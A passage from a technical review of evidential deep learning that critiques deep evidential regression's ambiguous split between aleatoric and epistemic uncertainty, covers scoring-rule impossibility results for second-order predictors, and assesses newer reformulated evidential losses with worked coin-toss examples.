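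The largest test was monocular depth estimation, predicting the distance to every pixel from a single photograph. Amini and colleagues trained on more than 27,000 pairs of indoor photographs and depth maps from NYU Depth v2. They measured calibration error, which is low when, for instance, 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. The evidential network scored 0.033, an ensemble 0.048 and dropout 0.126. A pass through the evidential network took 0.003 seconds, compared with 0.010 for an ensemble of five networks, which had five times as many parameters. The evidential network's estimated uncertainty was also higher on outdoor driving scenes, which were not in its training data, and on adversarial images.

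These results were good for 2020, when the paper appeared at a conference, but they were entirely empirical. In their reply to reviewers, Amini and colleagues agreed that the method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

### A curve of equally good fits

Within two years, Amini and various co-authors had applied the method to lidar navigation and molecular property prediction, and another group had applied it to medical scan restoration. By then, in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert and Lavin (2021) had pointed out a gap in its mathematics. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) worked out the consequences in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*.

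The network has four outputs, but a Student-t distribution has only three parameters: its center, width and degrees of freedom. The center depends on γ and the degrees of freedom on α. The other two outputs, ν and β, affect the likelihood only through the width, so a change in β can offset a change in ν and leave the likelihood of every possible label unchanged.

Suppose α is 2 and the squared width is 9. Then β(1 + 1/ν) must equal 18, and each of these predictions fits any dataset equally well:

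| ν | β | Squared width | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty per unit of error, 2ν + α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.4 | 9 | 16.4 | 1.64 | 22 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 9 | 1.64 | 16.4 | 2.2 |

With ν at 10, the outcome is noisy but the mean is fairly well known, so more data would help little. With ν at 0.1, there is little noise but the mean is almost unknown, so more data would help a lot. Both values give the same likelihood, so the likelihood can't be used to choose between these opposite conclusions about the same input.

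*Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (Wang, 2026) gives an especially clear version of the argument, using a related model. The likelihood depends on ν and β only through c = β(1 + 1/ν). The two variances always add up to c/(α−1), here 18, and ν only splits that total between them. So the network can learn its total uncertainty from the data, but not how much of it is epistemic.

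This also limits what the nine-dataset comparison can show. Every row of the table has the same log likelihood, so a network could do well on all nine datasets however it splits its uncertainty between noise and ignorance.

### Why the penalty does not settle it

The penalty does depend on ν separately, so it breaks the tie, but it favors a smaller ν whatever the data are. For any nonzero error, the penalty shrinks as ν shrinks, as the last column of the table shows, so the network can always reduce its loss by lowering ν and adjusting β to keep the width fixed. As ν approaches zero, the aleatoric variance goes to zero and the epistemic variance approaches the full 18.

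The penalty therefore favors the same end of the curve for every input, however many training examples are nearby. Meinert and Lavin add that the minimum at ν = 0 is numerically unstable, so in practice training fails to converge to it. They also argue that the penalty reverses the weights on the imaginary observations, since the mean is estimated from ν of them and the variance from 2α, so the total should be ν + 2α. The corrected penalty would be more consistent but would still push ν towards zero.

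If the loss has no useful minimum in ν, something else must determine the value of ν that a trained network outputs. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin looked for the explanation in the training process.

### What ν measures in practice

They repeated the cubic test with 1,000 points, drawing x uniformly between −4 and 4 and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They trained a small network from 50 random starts, for 500 epochs each, with λ = 0.01. The epistemic uncertainty was large outside the training range, much as Amini and colleagues had found. But the aleatoric uncertainty, which should have been 3 everywhere, formed a peak only about 0.7 high.

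The rest of the noise had gone into the epistemic part. Meinert and colleagues found that the width of the t-distribution settled near 3 and α near 2, the values in the table, so the total variance was about 18. An aleatoric standard deviation of 0.7 accounts for only 0.49 of that. The other 17.5 is epistemic variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.2. For comparison, a least-squares fit of a cubic polynomial to 1,000 such points would have a typical standard error of about 0.19. A neural network is more flexible than a cubic, so its true epistemic standard deviation would be somewhat higher, but still far below 4.2.

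Meinert and colleagues then tracked ν during training. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so the push weakens as the fit improves, and errors in the first epochs mostly determine how small ν ends up. A network that starts by predicting roughly zero everywhere misses by 64 at x = 4 and by almost nothing near x = 0, so ν should fall much further at the edges. If those low values carry over to inputs just beyond the edges, they would produce the rising uncertainty that makes the method look right.

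On this account, the epistemic output measures how quickly the network fitted each region. That speed is often related to the amount of data in the region, but two regions with equally many examples can get different values of ν because the curve is steeper in one of them.

The "unreasonable effectiveness" in the title of Meinert and colleagues' paper is a delay that keeps ν from simply collapsing to zero. When they attached a similar penalty to other likelihoods, the optimizer did drive ν to zero within machine precision, even with a very small λ. In evidential regression, the shared width slows this collapse. Early in training, large errors widen the t-distribution, which also lowers ν. Later, the width has to come back down towards 3, which favors a larger ν, against the penalty. The network starts moving along the curve of equal fits only after that, when the errors are small and the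 movement is slow.

### New definitions, and the depth test again

Since the likelihood does determine the width, Meinert and colleagues propose using it as the aleatoric standard deviation:

aleatoric = √(β(1+ν)/(αν)), epistemic = 1/√ν.

Every row of the table then has the same aleatoric value, 3, which is correct for the cubic data. In practice the fit is slightly off because a t-distribution with α near 2 is not quite Gaussian. The new epistemic measure is 0.32 for ν = 10 and 3.16 for ν = 0.1. It is a unitless ratio, so it cannot serve as an error bar on a position or an angle. It also still depends on the course of training.

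They also changed the penalty by dividing the error by the predicted width. The original penalty lowers ν for an error of 2 even where the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and such an error is unremarkable, so it raises the epistemic uncertainty in noisy regions. Dividing by the width should prevent this. The change made no significant difference on the cubic data, where the noise is constant. They then tried a flat line with one narrow pulse and noise ten times larger to the right of the pulse than to the left. Under the original penalty, the epistemic uncertainty was lopsided because the noise affected it. With a modified loss that normalizes the error and uses a Gaussian likelihood, it was correctly symmetric around the pulse, though results varied more between random starts. Amini and colleagues had tried a similar normalization in a supplementary experiment and also reported that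 it separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

The new definitions did less well on photographs. Meinert and colleagues reran the depth test with the original code and changed only the uncertainty formulas. Their own epistemic measure, 1/√ν, was less helpful for finding errors. The original epistemic uncertainty was nearly the same as the width of the t-distribution, which they had reclassified as aleatoric. This is unsurprising when ν is small, because almost all of the total variance then counts as epistemic, so the epistemic variance is close to c/(α−1), while the squared width is c/α. The good calibration in the original paper also fits this reading. Amini and colleagues assessed the calibration of the epistemic part, and error bars that reflect only epistemic uncertainty should be too narrow to cover noisy measurements unless the noise is negligible.

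Meinert and colleagues can only speculate about why the width picked out errors and unfamiliar scenes, but they had seen in the smaller experiments that it overshoots where the model fits badly. To check, they trained an ordinary network that outputs a Gaussian mean and variance, with no second-order distribution. Between 26,000 and 45,000 training steps, its standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. They expect that a similar shift explains much of evidential regression's success on this task.

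### Attempts at repair

Meinert and Lavin had already suggested giving up the fourth output. They fix the ratio of the two evidence counts, 2α = rν, with the same constant r for every input, and drop the penalty. The answer is then unique, but it depends on r. In the example with α = 2 and squared width 9, setting r = 1 gives an epistemic variance of 3.6, and r = 2 gives 6. Meinert and Lavin acknowledge that the method loses the overall scale of both uncertainties. Fixing the ratio also makes ν depend on α, which the network has to infer from the tails of the noise. In their simulations, estimates of the tail parameter were biased when samples were small. Real noise also often stops being Gaussian in the tails.

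*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on a particle-physics problem, predicting how likely a certain collision outcome is. With clean data, the fixed ratio and the penalty gave nearly identical accuracy, and the part of the uncertainty due to noise was well calibrated under both. With noise added to one region of the data, the version with the penalty did significantly worse.

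A prior belief about μ and σ² can also select a point on the curve. Wang proves that a KL penalty towards a fully specified normal-inverse-gamma prior gives exactly one value of ν for each width and α. However, two priors can make identical predictions about outcomes and still select different values of ν. Suppose one prior has ν = 10 and β = 16.4, another has ν = 0.1 and β = 1.64, and the network's prediction matches the one they both imply. The method then returns the ν of the chosen prior, so the designer's choice determines whether the epistemic variance is 1.64 or 16.4.

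Other repairs deal with training rather than the ambiguity. *Improving evidential deep learning via multi-task learning* (2021) adds a modified squared error because the network can reduce the likelihood loss by raising its uncertainty instead of improving its prediction. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, identify a different problem for inputs where α is close to 1, so both variances are very large. The network computes α as 1 + softplus(o), where o is a raw output. When o is −5, α is 1.007, and the slope of the softplus is also about 0.007. The loss gradient through α is multiplied by this slope, so it almost disappears. With a ReLU instead, the slope is zero, and the network cannot learn from that example how to change α.

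Their fix adds the term −|y − γ| × log(exp(α−1) − 1) to the loss, with its own weight. The logarithm undoes the softplus, so the term equals −|y − γ| × o. Its slope with respect to o has magnitude |y − γ|, however close α is to 1, so training can always raise α again.

To test it, Ye and colleagues deliberately started networks inside the problem region. On NYU depth estimation, the original method's calibration error was 0.226, compared with 0.024 with the new term. From an ordinary start, the errors were 0.137 and 0.029. Amini and colleagues had reported 0.033 for the original method on the same dataset, so either the method is sensitive to details of training or the two setups differ in some other way that affects calibration.

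The fix also conflicts with the original penalty, because the penalty lowers α when the prediction is wrong and the new term raises it. If the new term has at least as much weight as the penalty, the two together make errors increase the evidence for the variance. The new term involves neither ν nor β, so the split between noise and ignorance remains as undetermined as before.

The same is true of an extra term in *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025), a model that stands in for expensive simulations. The term divides the squared error by the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances. It can help to get that sum right, but the sum is the same in every row of the table.

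### What the defense keeps

Meinert and colleagues call evidential regression a heuristic rather than an exact measure of uncertainty, and say they cannot fundamentally repair it. They suspect that the ambiguity is one case of a wider limit on what second-order predictors can learn from ordinary labels. Jürgens and colleagues later reached a negative result that also covers regression. Haußmann and colleagues caution that the epistemic part of the uncertainty may not vanish even with unlimited data.

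But Meinert and colleagues also think the heuristic is useful where a rough ranking of inputs is enough, as when a system hands its most uncertain decisions to a person. Evidential regression provides this ranking without any examples of unfamiliar data. Its two evidence parameters also made its results more consistent across random starts than those of their simplified Gaussian version, which has only one. Some recent users have adopted this more modest view. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, describes its outputs as "operational evidential quantities" and evaluates them by calibration, how well they track errors and the quality of the final image.

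The ranking can fail too. Bahl and colleagues removed every training example within 40 GeV of a collision mass of 200 GeV and tested the networks across the gap. Uncertainty rose there for an ensemble and a Bayesian network but stayed flat for the evidential network. The evidential network's predictions in the gap happened to be good, because the true function changes slowly in that range, but nothing in its output indicated that the data were missing.

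## The case that labels cannot teach a network its own ignorance

Several papers between 2022 and 2024 formalized the wider limit that Meinert and colleagues had suspected. Some of the papers' theorems are wrong as stated, but the central claim has a short proof that doesn't depend on them.

### Averaging before or after the loss

Jürgens and colleagues sort evidential losses into outer and inner losses. An outer loss scores each possible first-order prediction against the label, then averages the scores over the second-order distribution. An inner loss averages the predictions first, then scores the average. Sensoy and colleagues' squared error is an outer loss, as are the losses of Malinin and Gales and of Charpentier and colleagues. Amini and colleagues' regression likelihood is an inner loss, as is log S − log α_y, which Sensoy and colleagues tried and rejected.

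Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10. Under the squared gap, a Beta distribution with mean 0.7 and pseudo-count S has an average outer loss of 0.21 + 0.21/(S + 1), where the second term is the variance of the Beta. The loss is 0.229 for S = 10 and 0.2102 for S = 1,000. The Bayesian posterior from a flat prior, Beta(8, 4), has a loss of 0.228, so a forecaster who claims to have seen a thousand tosses gets a lower loss than one who honestly reports ten. Raising S always lowers the loss, so no Beta distribution minimizes it. The loss approaches 0.21 as the distribution collapses to a point at 0.7. Bengs and colleagues point out that this happens at every sample size.

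The general reason is Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, such as squared error or log loss, the loss of the average prediction is never larger than the average loss of the predictions, so replacing a spread-out distribution with a point at its mean never raises an outer loss. Under a concave loss, which is rare, the best report after 7 heads in 10 flips would be certainty that the coin always lands heads, even though the three tails have already ruled that out.

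Bengs and colleagues note that the same thing happens one level down, with forecasts of outcomes. If a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, a forecaster scored on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome does best by announcing 1. The average gap equals the error rate of someone who guesses at random, choosing heads with the announced probability, and that person would make the fewest errors by always guessing the likelier side. An outer loss similarly rewards a network for putting all its belief on a single probability instead of spreading it over several.

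Jürgens and colleagues extended the result from a coin to networks flexible enough to represent any second-order prediction. They then trained a small network 40 times from different random starts on the same 1,000 labeled points. With an outer loss and no penalty, both Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs. A penalty on low entropy greatly slowed the growth.

Inner losses have a different problem in classification. They determine the proportions of the Dirichlet parameters but not their sum, much as training fails to determine ν in evidential regression. For example, the Dirichlets (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) have the same mean, so the log loss of the mean is −log 0.75 = 0.288 for both when the first class is correct. In the 40 runs, the parameters from the inner loss varied widely on identical data.

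Ordinary logistic regression has a redundant parameter too, and statisticians remove it by fixing the output for one class. Jürgens and colleagues explain that this can't be done here because it would fix the epistemic uncertainty in advance. For example, if the last Dirichlet parameter always equaled 1, the pseudo-count would be 1 divided by the probability of the last class, however much data there was.

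A penalty towards the flat Dirichlet breaks the tie in favor of the flattest distribution with the right mean. Among Beta distributions with mean 0.9, the flattest has a pseudo-count of a little over 9. Minimizing a lightly penalized inner loss would give a pseudo-count near that number whether there were ten tosses or ten thousand.

For counts, such as the number of calls arriving in an hour, labels can identify a single second-order distribution, but its width still doesn't measure the network's ignorance. The usual choice is a Gamma distribution over the average rate. Averaging over it gives a negative binomial distribution, which determines the Gamma's two parameters. Jürgens and colleagues nevertheless call the resulting uncertainty arbitrary, because the training loss selects whichever Gamma gives the best-fitting negative binomial. If the calls vary more than they would at a constant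 rate, the Gamma stays wide however many hours of data the network trains on.

### A fair coin and a trick coin

The problem is not confined to these particular formulas. Let a forecaster hold some belief about a coin's heads probability, and let m be the mean of that belief. The forecaster reports a second-order distribution R, and a loss L compares R with the next toss. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected loss is

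m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails).

Everything about the belief except its mean has dropped out, because a single toss lands heads with probability m however the belief is spread.

Suppose one person is certain that the coin is fair, and another thinks it has either two heads or two tails, with even odds. Both beliefs have a mean of one half, so any given report has the same expected loss for both people. If "certainly fair" is the best report for the first person, it is also a best report for the second, who is sure the coin is not fair. A strictly proper rule would make each person's true belief the unique best report, so no choice of L is strictly proper. This holds even if L is not convex or continuous. The argument extends to more classes and to numerical outcomes, with the averaged predictive distribution in place of m.

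Training on many labels does not solve the problem, because the training loss is a sum of terms that each contain one label. If the same input appears many times, the average loss depends only on the proportions of its labels. The same prediction therefore minimizes the average loss for nine heads in 10 tosses and for 900 in 1,000, although the 1,000 tosses justify a much narrower belief about the coin's bias.

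Scoring two tosses of the same coin together would distinguish the fair coin from the trick coin, since the fair coin gives matching results half the time and the trick coin always does. A dataset with at most one label per input contains no such pairs.

### The scoring-rule theorems

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) set out to prove something stronger in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They define a second-order scoring rule as the expected loss above and keep the usual meanings of proper and strictly proper. For classification, their theorem denies that the rule can even be proper in either of two cases:

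- **Case (i).** The loss is almost continuous, and one prediction has a lower loss than another exactly when it gives the observed class a higher mean probability.
- **Case (ii).** For some class, one prediction has a lower loss than another that gives the class a higher mean probability. A further condition compares how much each prediction's loss would rise, summed over the other classes, if one of those classes occurred instead. The sum must be no larger for the first prediction.

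Bengs and colleagues interpret case (i) as generalizing losses with too little regularization, which push predictions towards a point. Case (ii) generalizes losses with too much regularization, which push predictions towards the flat distribution.

The Brier score of the mean prediction for two classes is a simple counterexample to case (i) as worded in the January 2023 preprint. The score is continuous, and its loss is lower exactly when the observed class has a higher mean probability. But it is proper, because the expected loss is smallest when the reported mean equals the believed mean, and a truthful report always meets that condition. It isn't strictly proper, because any other distribution with the same mean does equally well.

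The proof of case (i) compares a truthful report with a report that tails is certain, and it works only if some belief has a mean m below a threshold. For the Brier score of the mean, the threshold is m/2, so no belief qualifies because m is never below m/2. The corresponding case for regression covers losses that are lower exactly when the mean prediction is closer to the outcome. The squared error of the mean prediction is one such loss, and it is also proper.

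Case (ii) holds for two classes. With three or more, its proof has a gap, because the last condition weights the classes equally while the expected loss weights them by probability. The Brier score of the mean is again a counterexample. With the first class as the observed one, a belief with mean probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a report with means (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) satisfy every condition, yet the score is proper.

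Bengs and colleagues' main conclusion is right despite these errors: second-order prediction has no counterpart to the strictly proper rules of ordinary forecasting. Propriety alone is a weak property, since even a loss that gives every report the same score is proper. Inner Dirichlet losses such as the log loss of the mean are also proper, yet they leave the pseudo-count undetermined. A designer who wants the network to report its ignorance needs a strictly proper loss, and the comparison between the fair coin and the trick coin shows that none exists, without relying on any of the theorem's conditions.

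Their other regression case also holds, and it applies to Amini and colleagues' loss. That loss multiplies the error by the evidence, so for a noisy outcome the penalty grows without limit as ν does. A forecaster who knew the mean exactly would therefore score badly for reporting that certainty.

Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between a second-order prediction, which is about probabilities, and a label, which is only an outcome. Learning a distribution over probabilities would normally involve observing a sample of probabilities, but each input has just one true probability, so no such sample can exist. They conclude that learning second-order predictions has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which affects the resulting uncertainty estimate.

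### What the network learns instead

Most evidential losses include a penalty that pulls the predicted distribution towards a flat one. This penalty acts somewhat like a prior and prevents the distribution from collapsing to a point. Shen and colleagues worked out exactly which distribution this training produces.

Take the log loss averaged over the second-order distribution, plus λ times the KL divergence from that distribution to a starting Dirichlet. Let η_k be the true probability of class k at some input. Averaged over the labels, the first part becomes the expected value of −Σ η_k log p_k. The distribution that minimizes the total has a density proportional to

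starting density × exp(Σ η_k log p_k / λ).

The exponential is a product of powers, with each p_k raised to η_k/λ. Multiplying a Dirichlet density by powers of the p_k adds those powers to its parameters, exactly as observations do. The optimum is therefore

Dirichlet(starting parameters + true probabilities/λ).

With a flat prior, λ = 0.01 and true probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the result is Beta(91, 11). The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula.

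For a finite run of tosses, the observed proportions take the place of the true probabilities. The table compares the result with exact Bayesian updating from a flat start:

| Heads seen | Bayesian belief | Standard deviation | Evidential optimum, λ = 0.01 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.236 | Beta(101, 1) | 0.0097 |
| 9 in 10 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.103 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.031 |
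| 90 in 100 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.031 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.031 |
| 900 in 1,000 | Beta(901, 101) | 0.0095 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.031 |
| 9,000 in 10,000 | Beta(9001, 1001) | 0.0030 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.031 |

The two agree at 100 tosses because 100 is 1/λ. With fewer tosses the evidential answer is overconfident, and with more it is too cautious. In the first row, after a single head, the loss is lowest for a prediction about as narrow as a Bayesian learner would reach after a thousand tosses, and the uncertainty then grows as more data arrive. Real datasets usually have one label per image, so a network flexible enough to fit every label separately would be in the same situation at each training image.

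Shen and colleagues show that several methods with different justifications share this optimum, including Malinin and Gales's reverse-KL loss, on its ordinary training images, and Charpentier and colleagues' loss. Malinin and Gales's hand-chosen target of 100 extra observations corresponds to λ = 0.01. Their loss assigns Beta(51, 51) to an evenly ambiguous image, which matches the formula's result for true probabilities of one half. Charpentier and colleagues' weight of 0.00001 corresponds to 100,000 imaginary observations per input, if the density models in the network can produce that much evidence.

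By the same formula, the ideal solution to that loss with a weight of 1 is the true posterior for one label, as the Bayesian argument for the loss claims, but not for many. With a flat prior, a single head gives Beta(2, 1), which is correct. After 9,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the optimum is Beta(1.9, 1.1), which still carries the weight of one observation.

Sensoy and colleagues' squared error also has a fixed target, but Shen and colleagues find no closed formula for it. They analyze a plain KL penalty, whereas the original method resets the parameter of the correct class before computing the penalty. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, minimizing the original method's loss numerically with the penalty at full weight gives about Beta(5.4, 1), again at any sample size.

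The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is also wrong. A coin with a 90% chance of heads has an entropy of 0.325 nats, which is the aleatoric uncertainty a method should report. The expected entropy of the evidential optimum is 0.34 nats with λ = 0.01 and 0.52 nats with λ = 1, so the reported randomness of the coin depends on a training setting.

The exact result assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the optimum and training that finds it. To test whether it describes real networks, Shen and colleagues trained several evidential models on samples of different sizes. Accuracy on held-out data rose with the sample size, but the average mutual information, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, stayed almost constant.

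The theorem also applies only where there are training data. Elsewhere the loss has no term, so the output depends on the architecture and the random initialization, unless the designer adds unfamiliar examples to the training data, as Malinin and Gales did.

Shen and colleagues consider the 2023 scoring-rule result of limited use because it covers expected losses on labels, while evidential methods in practice minimize a KL divergence to a target distribution. This objection is fair for distillation, where the target comes from the predictions of other networks. It is less convincing for ordinary evidential training, where the target is the starting Dirichlet with 1/λ added to the labeled class. The divergence is then a loss that compares a prediction with one label, so the argument from the mean applies in full.

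### Why no single λ is right

For one coin, the fix is to set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of tosses. The formula then adds the actual counts of heads and tails to the starting parameters, so the result is exactly the Bayesian posterior. Bengs and colleagues describe the fault as using one prior per training example instead of a single prior for the whole dataset, which is why the prior's influence never fades. They also see a drawback in making λ shrink as the data grow. Somebody has to supply n, so the uncertainty then comes from outside the learner.

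With several inputs, even tuning λ stops working. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 tosses of one coin and 10 of another, each with 90% heads, and the network's input identifies the coin. Setting λ to 1/10,000 gives the right answer for the first coin, but for the second it gives Beta(9001, 1001) instead of Beta(10, 2), with a standard deviation about 34 times too small. Setting λ to 1/10 corrects the second coin but gives the first Beta(10, 2) as well, as if it had been tossed only ten times, and any value in between is wrong for both.

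The right λ would have to vary from input to input, as 1 divided by the number of observations that bear on each. For photographs, nobody knows that number, and it is what the network was supposed to estimate. Charpentier and colleagues' density models can be seen as an attempt to get it from the architecture, but the scale of their evidence depends on the encoder, and their loss pulls the total evidence towards the same value wherever there are training data.

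### The disputed proofs of 2022

Bengs and colleagues published the first general results of this kind in 2022, but part of their paper doesn't hold up. They set two requirements for a second-order loss, stated for repeated tosses of one coin. First, expected uncertainty must never rise as the number of tosses grows, and must fall at some point. Second, the best prediction must converge to a point mass at the true probability as the number of tosses goes to infinity.

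In their first theorem, Bengs and colleagues correctly show that an outer loss without a penalty violates the first requirement, because the prediction is already a point after one toss. The other two theorems cover losses with a penalty for low entropy. If λ is above a certain bound, the prediction never converges to a point. If λ is below another bound, the prediction collapses to a point at once, as it does without a penalty. Bengs and colleagues acknowledged that some values of λ might lie between the two bounds, where neither theorem applies.

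Shen and colleagues found an error in both of these proofs, which treat the entropy of a point mass as zero. The entropy of a density can be negative. A density spread evenly over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is 0 for the whole range from 0 to 1 and −4.6 for an interval of width 0.01. It falls without limit as the interval shrinks, so the entropy of a point mass is minus infinity. Treating it as zero gives complete certainty the same penalty as the flat distribution, when the correct penalty is infinite for any λ above zero.

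The theorem about small λ is false, because the collapse never happens with a penalty. The theorem about large λ becomes stronger and needs no bound, because the exact optimum has a fixed width for every positive λ. The first requirement also fails in the table of coin tosses above, where the standard deviation rises from 0.0097 after one toss to 0.031.

Bengs and colleagues report their simulations using a version of entropy that divides the range of probabilities into bins, so that a point mass scores zero. The theorem still fails with this version. Moving a small share δ of the probability to another bin raises the loss roughly in proportion to δ, but raises the entropy by about δ log(1/δ). For small enough δ, the gain in entropy outweighs the added loss however small λ is, so some spread is always better than a point mass.

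The simulations have a separate problem. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and a coin with a 5% chance of heads, with between 10 and 100,000 tosses, and searched for the prediction that minimized the penalized squared error. They allowed mixtures of two Dirichlet distributions and averaged the results over ten runs. With 1,000 bins, entropy measured in bits runs from 0 for a point to 9.97 for the flat distribution. These are some of their results for the fair coin:

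| λ | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.530 | 4.869 | 3.441 | 1.575 |
| 1 | 8.189 | 6.430 | 4.935 | 3.215 |
| 10 | 9.678 | 8.190 | 6.530 | 4.870 |

The entropies depend almost entirely on λ divided by the number of tosses. For instance, 6.530 appears both for λ = 0.1 with 100 tosses and for λ = 10 with 10,000. If the loss included a separate penalty for every toss, as it does in the theorems, each row would be roughly constant, and the first would stay near 9.7.

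This seems to be because the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset of N tosses. In that case, the best prediction under squared error is a bell curve with variance λ/(2N), cut off at 0 and 1. For λ = 0.1 and N = 100, its entropy after binning is 6.53, which matches the table. The results for λ = 0.00001 don't fit this pattern. They are zero throughout, even though λ/N with 10 tosses is the same as for λ = 0.1 with 100,000 tosses, where the entropy is 1.575.

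The table can't support the claim that penalized losses fail to converge. Bengs and colleagues present it as consistent with their theorems because, for large λ, the prediction is still far from a point after 100,000 tosses. But the entropy in the last row is still falling by about 1.66 bits for every tenfold increase in data. This matches the square-root rule, and a loss that follows that rule eventually converges. Shen and colleagues' formula and their experiments with different sample sizes are much better evidence for the claim.

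The simulations do support a narrower complaint from Bengs and colleagues, that the uncertainty does not reflect how random the coin is. With λ = 1 and 100,000 tosses, the entropy is 3.215 for the fair coin and 3.207 for the biased one. A Bayesian learner would be much surer of the biased coin's probability, with a standard deviation of 0.0007 compared with 0.0016. Even with the penalty counted once, squared error would need a λ of 0.5 to give the right uncertainty for the fair coin and about 0.1 for the biased one.

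## The reply from evidential learning: reformulated losses

Several research groups published new evidential losses in 2025 and 2026. They kept the Dirichlet output and the ordinary labels, and changed the penalty, the last layer or the derivation. The two coins from the previous section, one tossed 10,000 times and the other 10 times, are a test of each new loss. A faithful method would give the first coin a pseudo-count hundreds of times larger than the second coin's. If a training setting fixes the pseudo-count, both coins get the same one.

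### Penalizing all the evidence

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, object that Sensoy and colleagues' penalty exempts the correct class, so nothing limits the evidence for that class. They argue that networks learn to turn any large internal activation into large evidence, even when the input is noise.

Their replacement comes from variational inference, which approximates a posterior by optimization. The derivation has four steps:

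1. Treat the class probabilities at an input as unknown, with a flat Dirichlet as the prior.
2. Add the network's evidence to the prior's parameters, and use the resulting Dirichlet as an approximate posterior.
3. Bound the log probability of the observed label from below. The bound is the label's expected log likelihood minus the KL divergence from the network's Dirichlet to the prior, and training maximizes it.
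4. Treat the label as a measurement of the class probabilities with Gaussian noise. This turns the likelihood term into Sensoy and colleagues' expected squared error.

The loss is therefore the old squared error plus β times a KL penalty that covers every class. In the derivation, β is twice the variance of the assumed label noise, but Tang and colleagues choose it by performance on validation data. This gives 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images.

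The new loss fails the coin test. With β = 0.1 and 90% heads, its minimum is at about Beta(7.4, 1.5), a pseudo-count of about 9, whether the coin is tossed 10 times or 10,000. Bayes' rule justifies the addition in step 2 when the counts are observed, but here the network outputs the counts itself, and the bound in step 3 involves only one label.

Tang and colleagues also replace the last layer, using one that stores a learned vector, or prototype, for each class and computes the evidence as softplus(γ × (c − m)). Here c is the cosine of the angle between the input's features and the prototype, and γ and m are learned parameters. With γ = 20 and m = 0.5, a perfect match (c = 1) gives evidence of 10, a cosine of 0.6 gives 2.1 and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.002. The evidence depends on the features only through this angle, so unusually large activations no longer raise it. But the maximum evidence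 for a class doesn't depend on how many training images the class has.

Their generalization bound does depend on the number of training examples, n. With high probability, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. Because the bound is on the loss, more data only bring the network closer to a prediction whose width is fixed by β.

They also claim that adding exactly 1 to the evidence is the best choice, because the bound grows with the prior's parameters. Their proof doesn't support this. The growth comes from a factor for the maximum total evidence. They multiply by this factor in one step and divide by it in the next, so it should cancel. Without it, the bound's main term falls slightly as the prior's parameters grow.

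The experiments are more favorable. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the new method detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.804 for Sensoy and colleagues' method and 0.873 for an ensemble of five. For networks trained on blood cell images, the older method scored between 0.15 and 0.43 at detecting three other kinds of medical image, so it was usually more confident on the unfamiliar images. The new method scored between 0.72 and 0.77. The penalty and the new layer both contributed. The AUROC for SVHN was 0.333 with neither, 0.825 with the penalty alone, and 0.815 with the new layer alone.

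### Counting each label more than once

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from generalized Bayesian inference, which lets the user decide how much weight an observation carries. In this method, a label adds τ instead of 1 to the parameter of its class.

The resulting loss is the one Shen and colleagues analyzed, with τ in place of 1/λ, so the best prediction has total evidence of τ at every input. Liu and colleagues add a rule for setting τ and another for setting the strength of the prior.

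The prior's strength W, the sum of its parameters, shrinks as evidence grows. With ten classes and the paper's settings, W is 10 with no evidence, 1.36 when the total evidence is 1, and 0.51 when it is 100. Confident predictions therefore stay closer to what the network learned.

τ is 100 divided by a running sum of the average pseudo-counts seen so far in training, with a minimum of 1. The sum depends on the network's own outputs and on how long training has run, so τ doesn't measure how many examples lie near any particular input. With ten classes, the pseudo-count is always at least about 2.35, so the sum passes 100 after at most 43 terms. Training lasted 200 epochs, so even if the sum gained only one term per epoch, τ would be 1 for most of the run. When τ is 1, the best prediction for a coin with 90% heads is Beta(1.4, 0.6), however many tosses there were.

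Liu and colleagues concede that evidential methods don't reduce epistemic uncertainty to zero even with unlimited data, and propose calling what the methods report distributional uncertainty instead. As support, they show that for large pseudo-counts S the mutual information is close to (K − 1)/(2S), so it shrinks as vacuity does. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the formula gives 0.0005, which matches the exact value. In their experiments, vacuity, mutual information and variance rose and fell together. But all three are functions of the same Dirichlet, so their agreement can't show that the Dirichlet's pseudo-count is right. The disagreement among ensemble members followed a different pattern on corrupted images.

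As a classifier, the method compares well with earlier evidential networks. On CIFAR-10 it reached 90.2% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.046, compared with 83.6% and 0.129 for Sensoy and colleagues' method. The newer method's vacuity separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.926, compared with 0.791, though the standard deviation over five runs was 0.060.

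### Examples that produce no evidence

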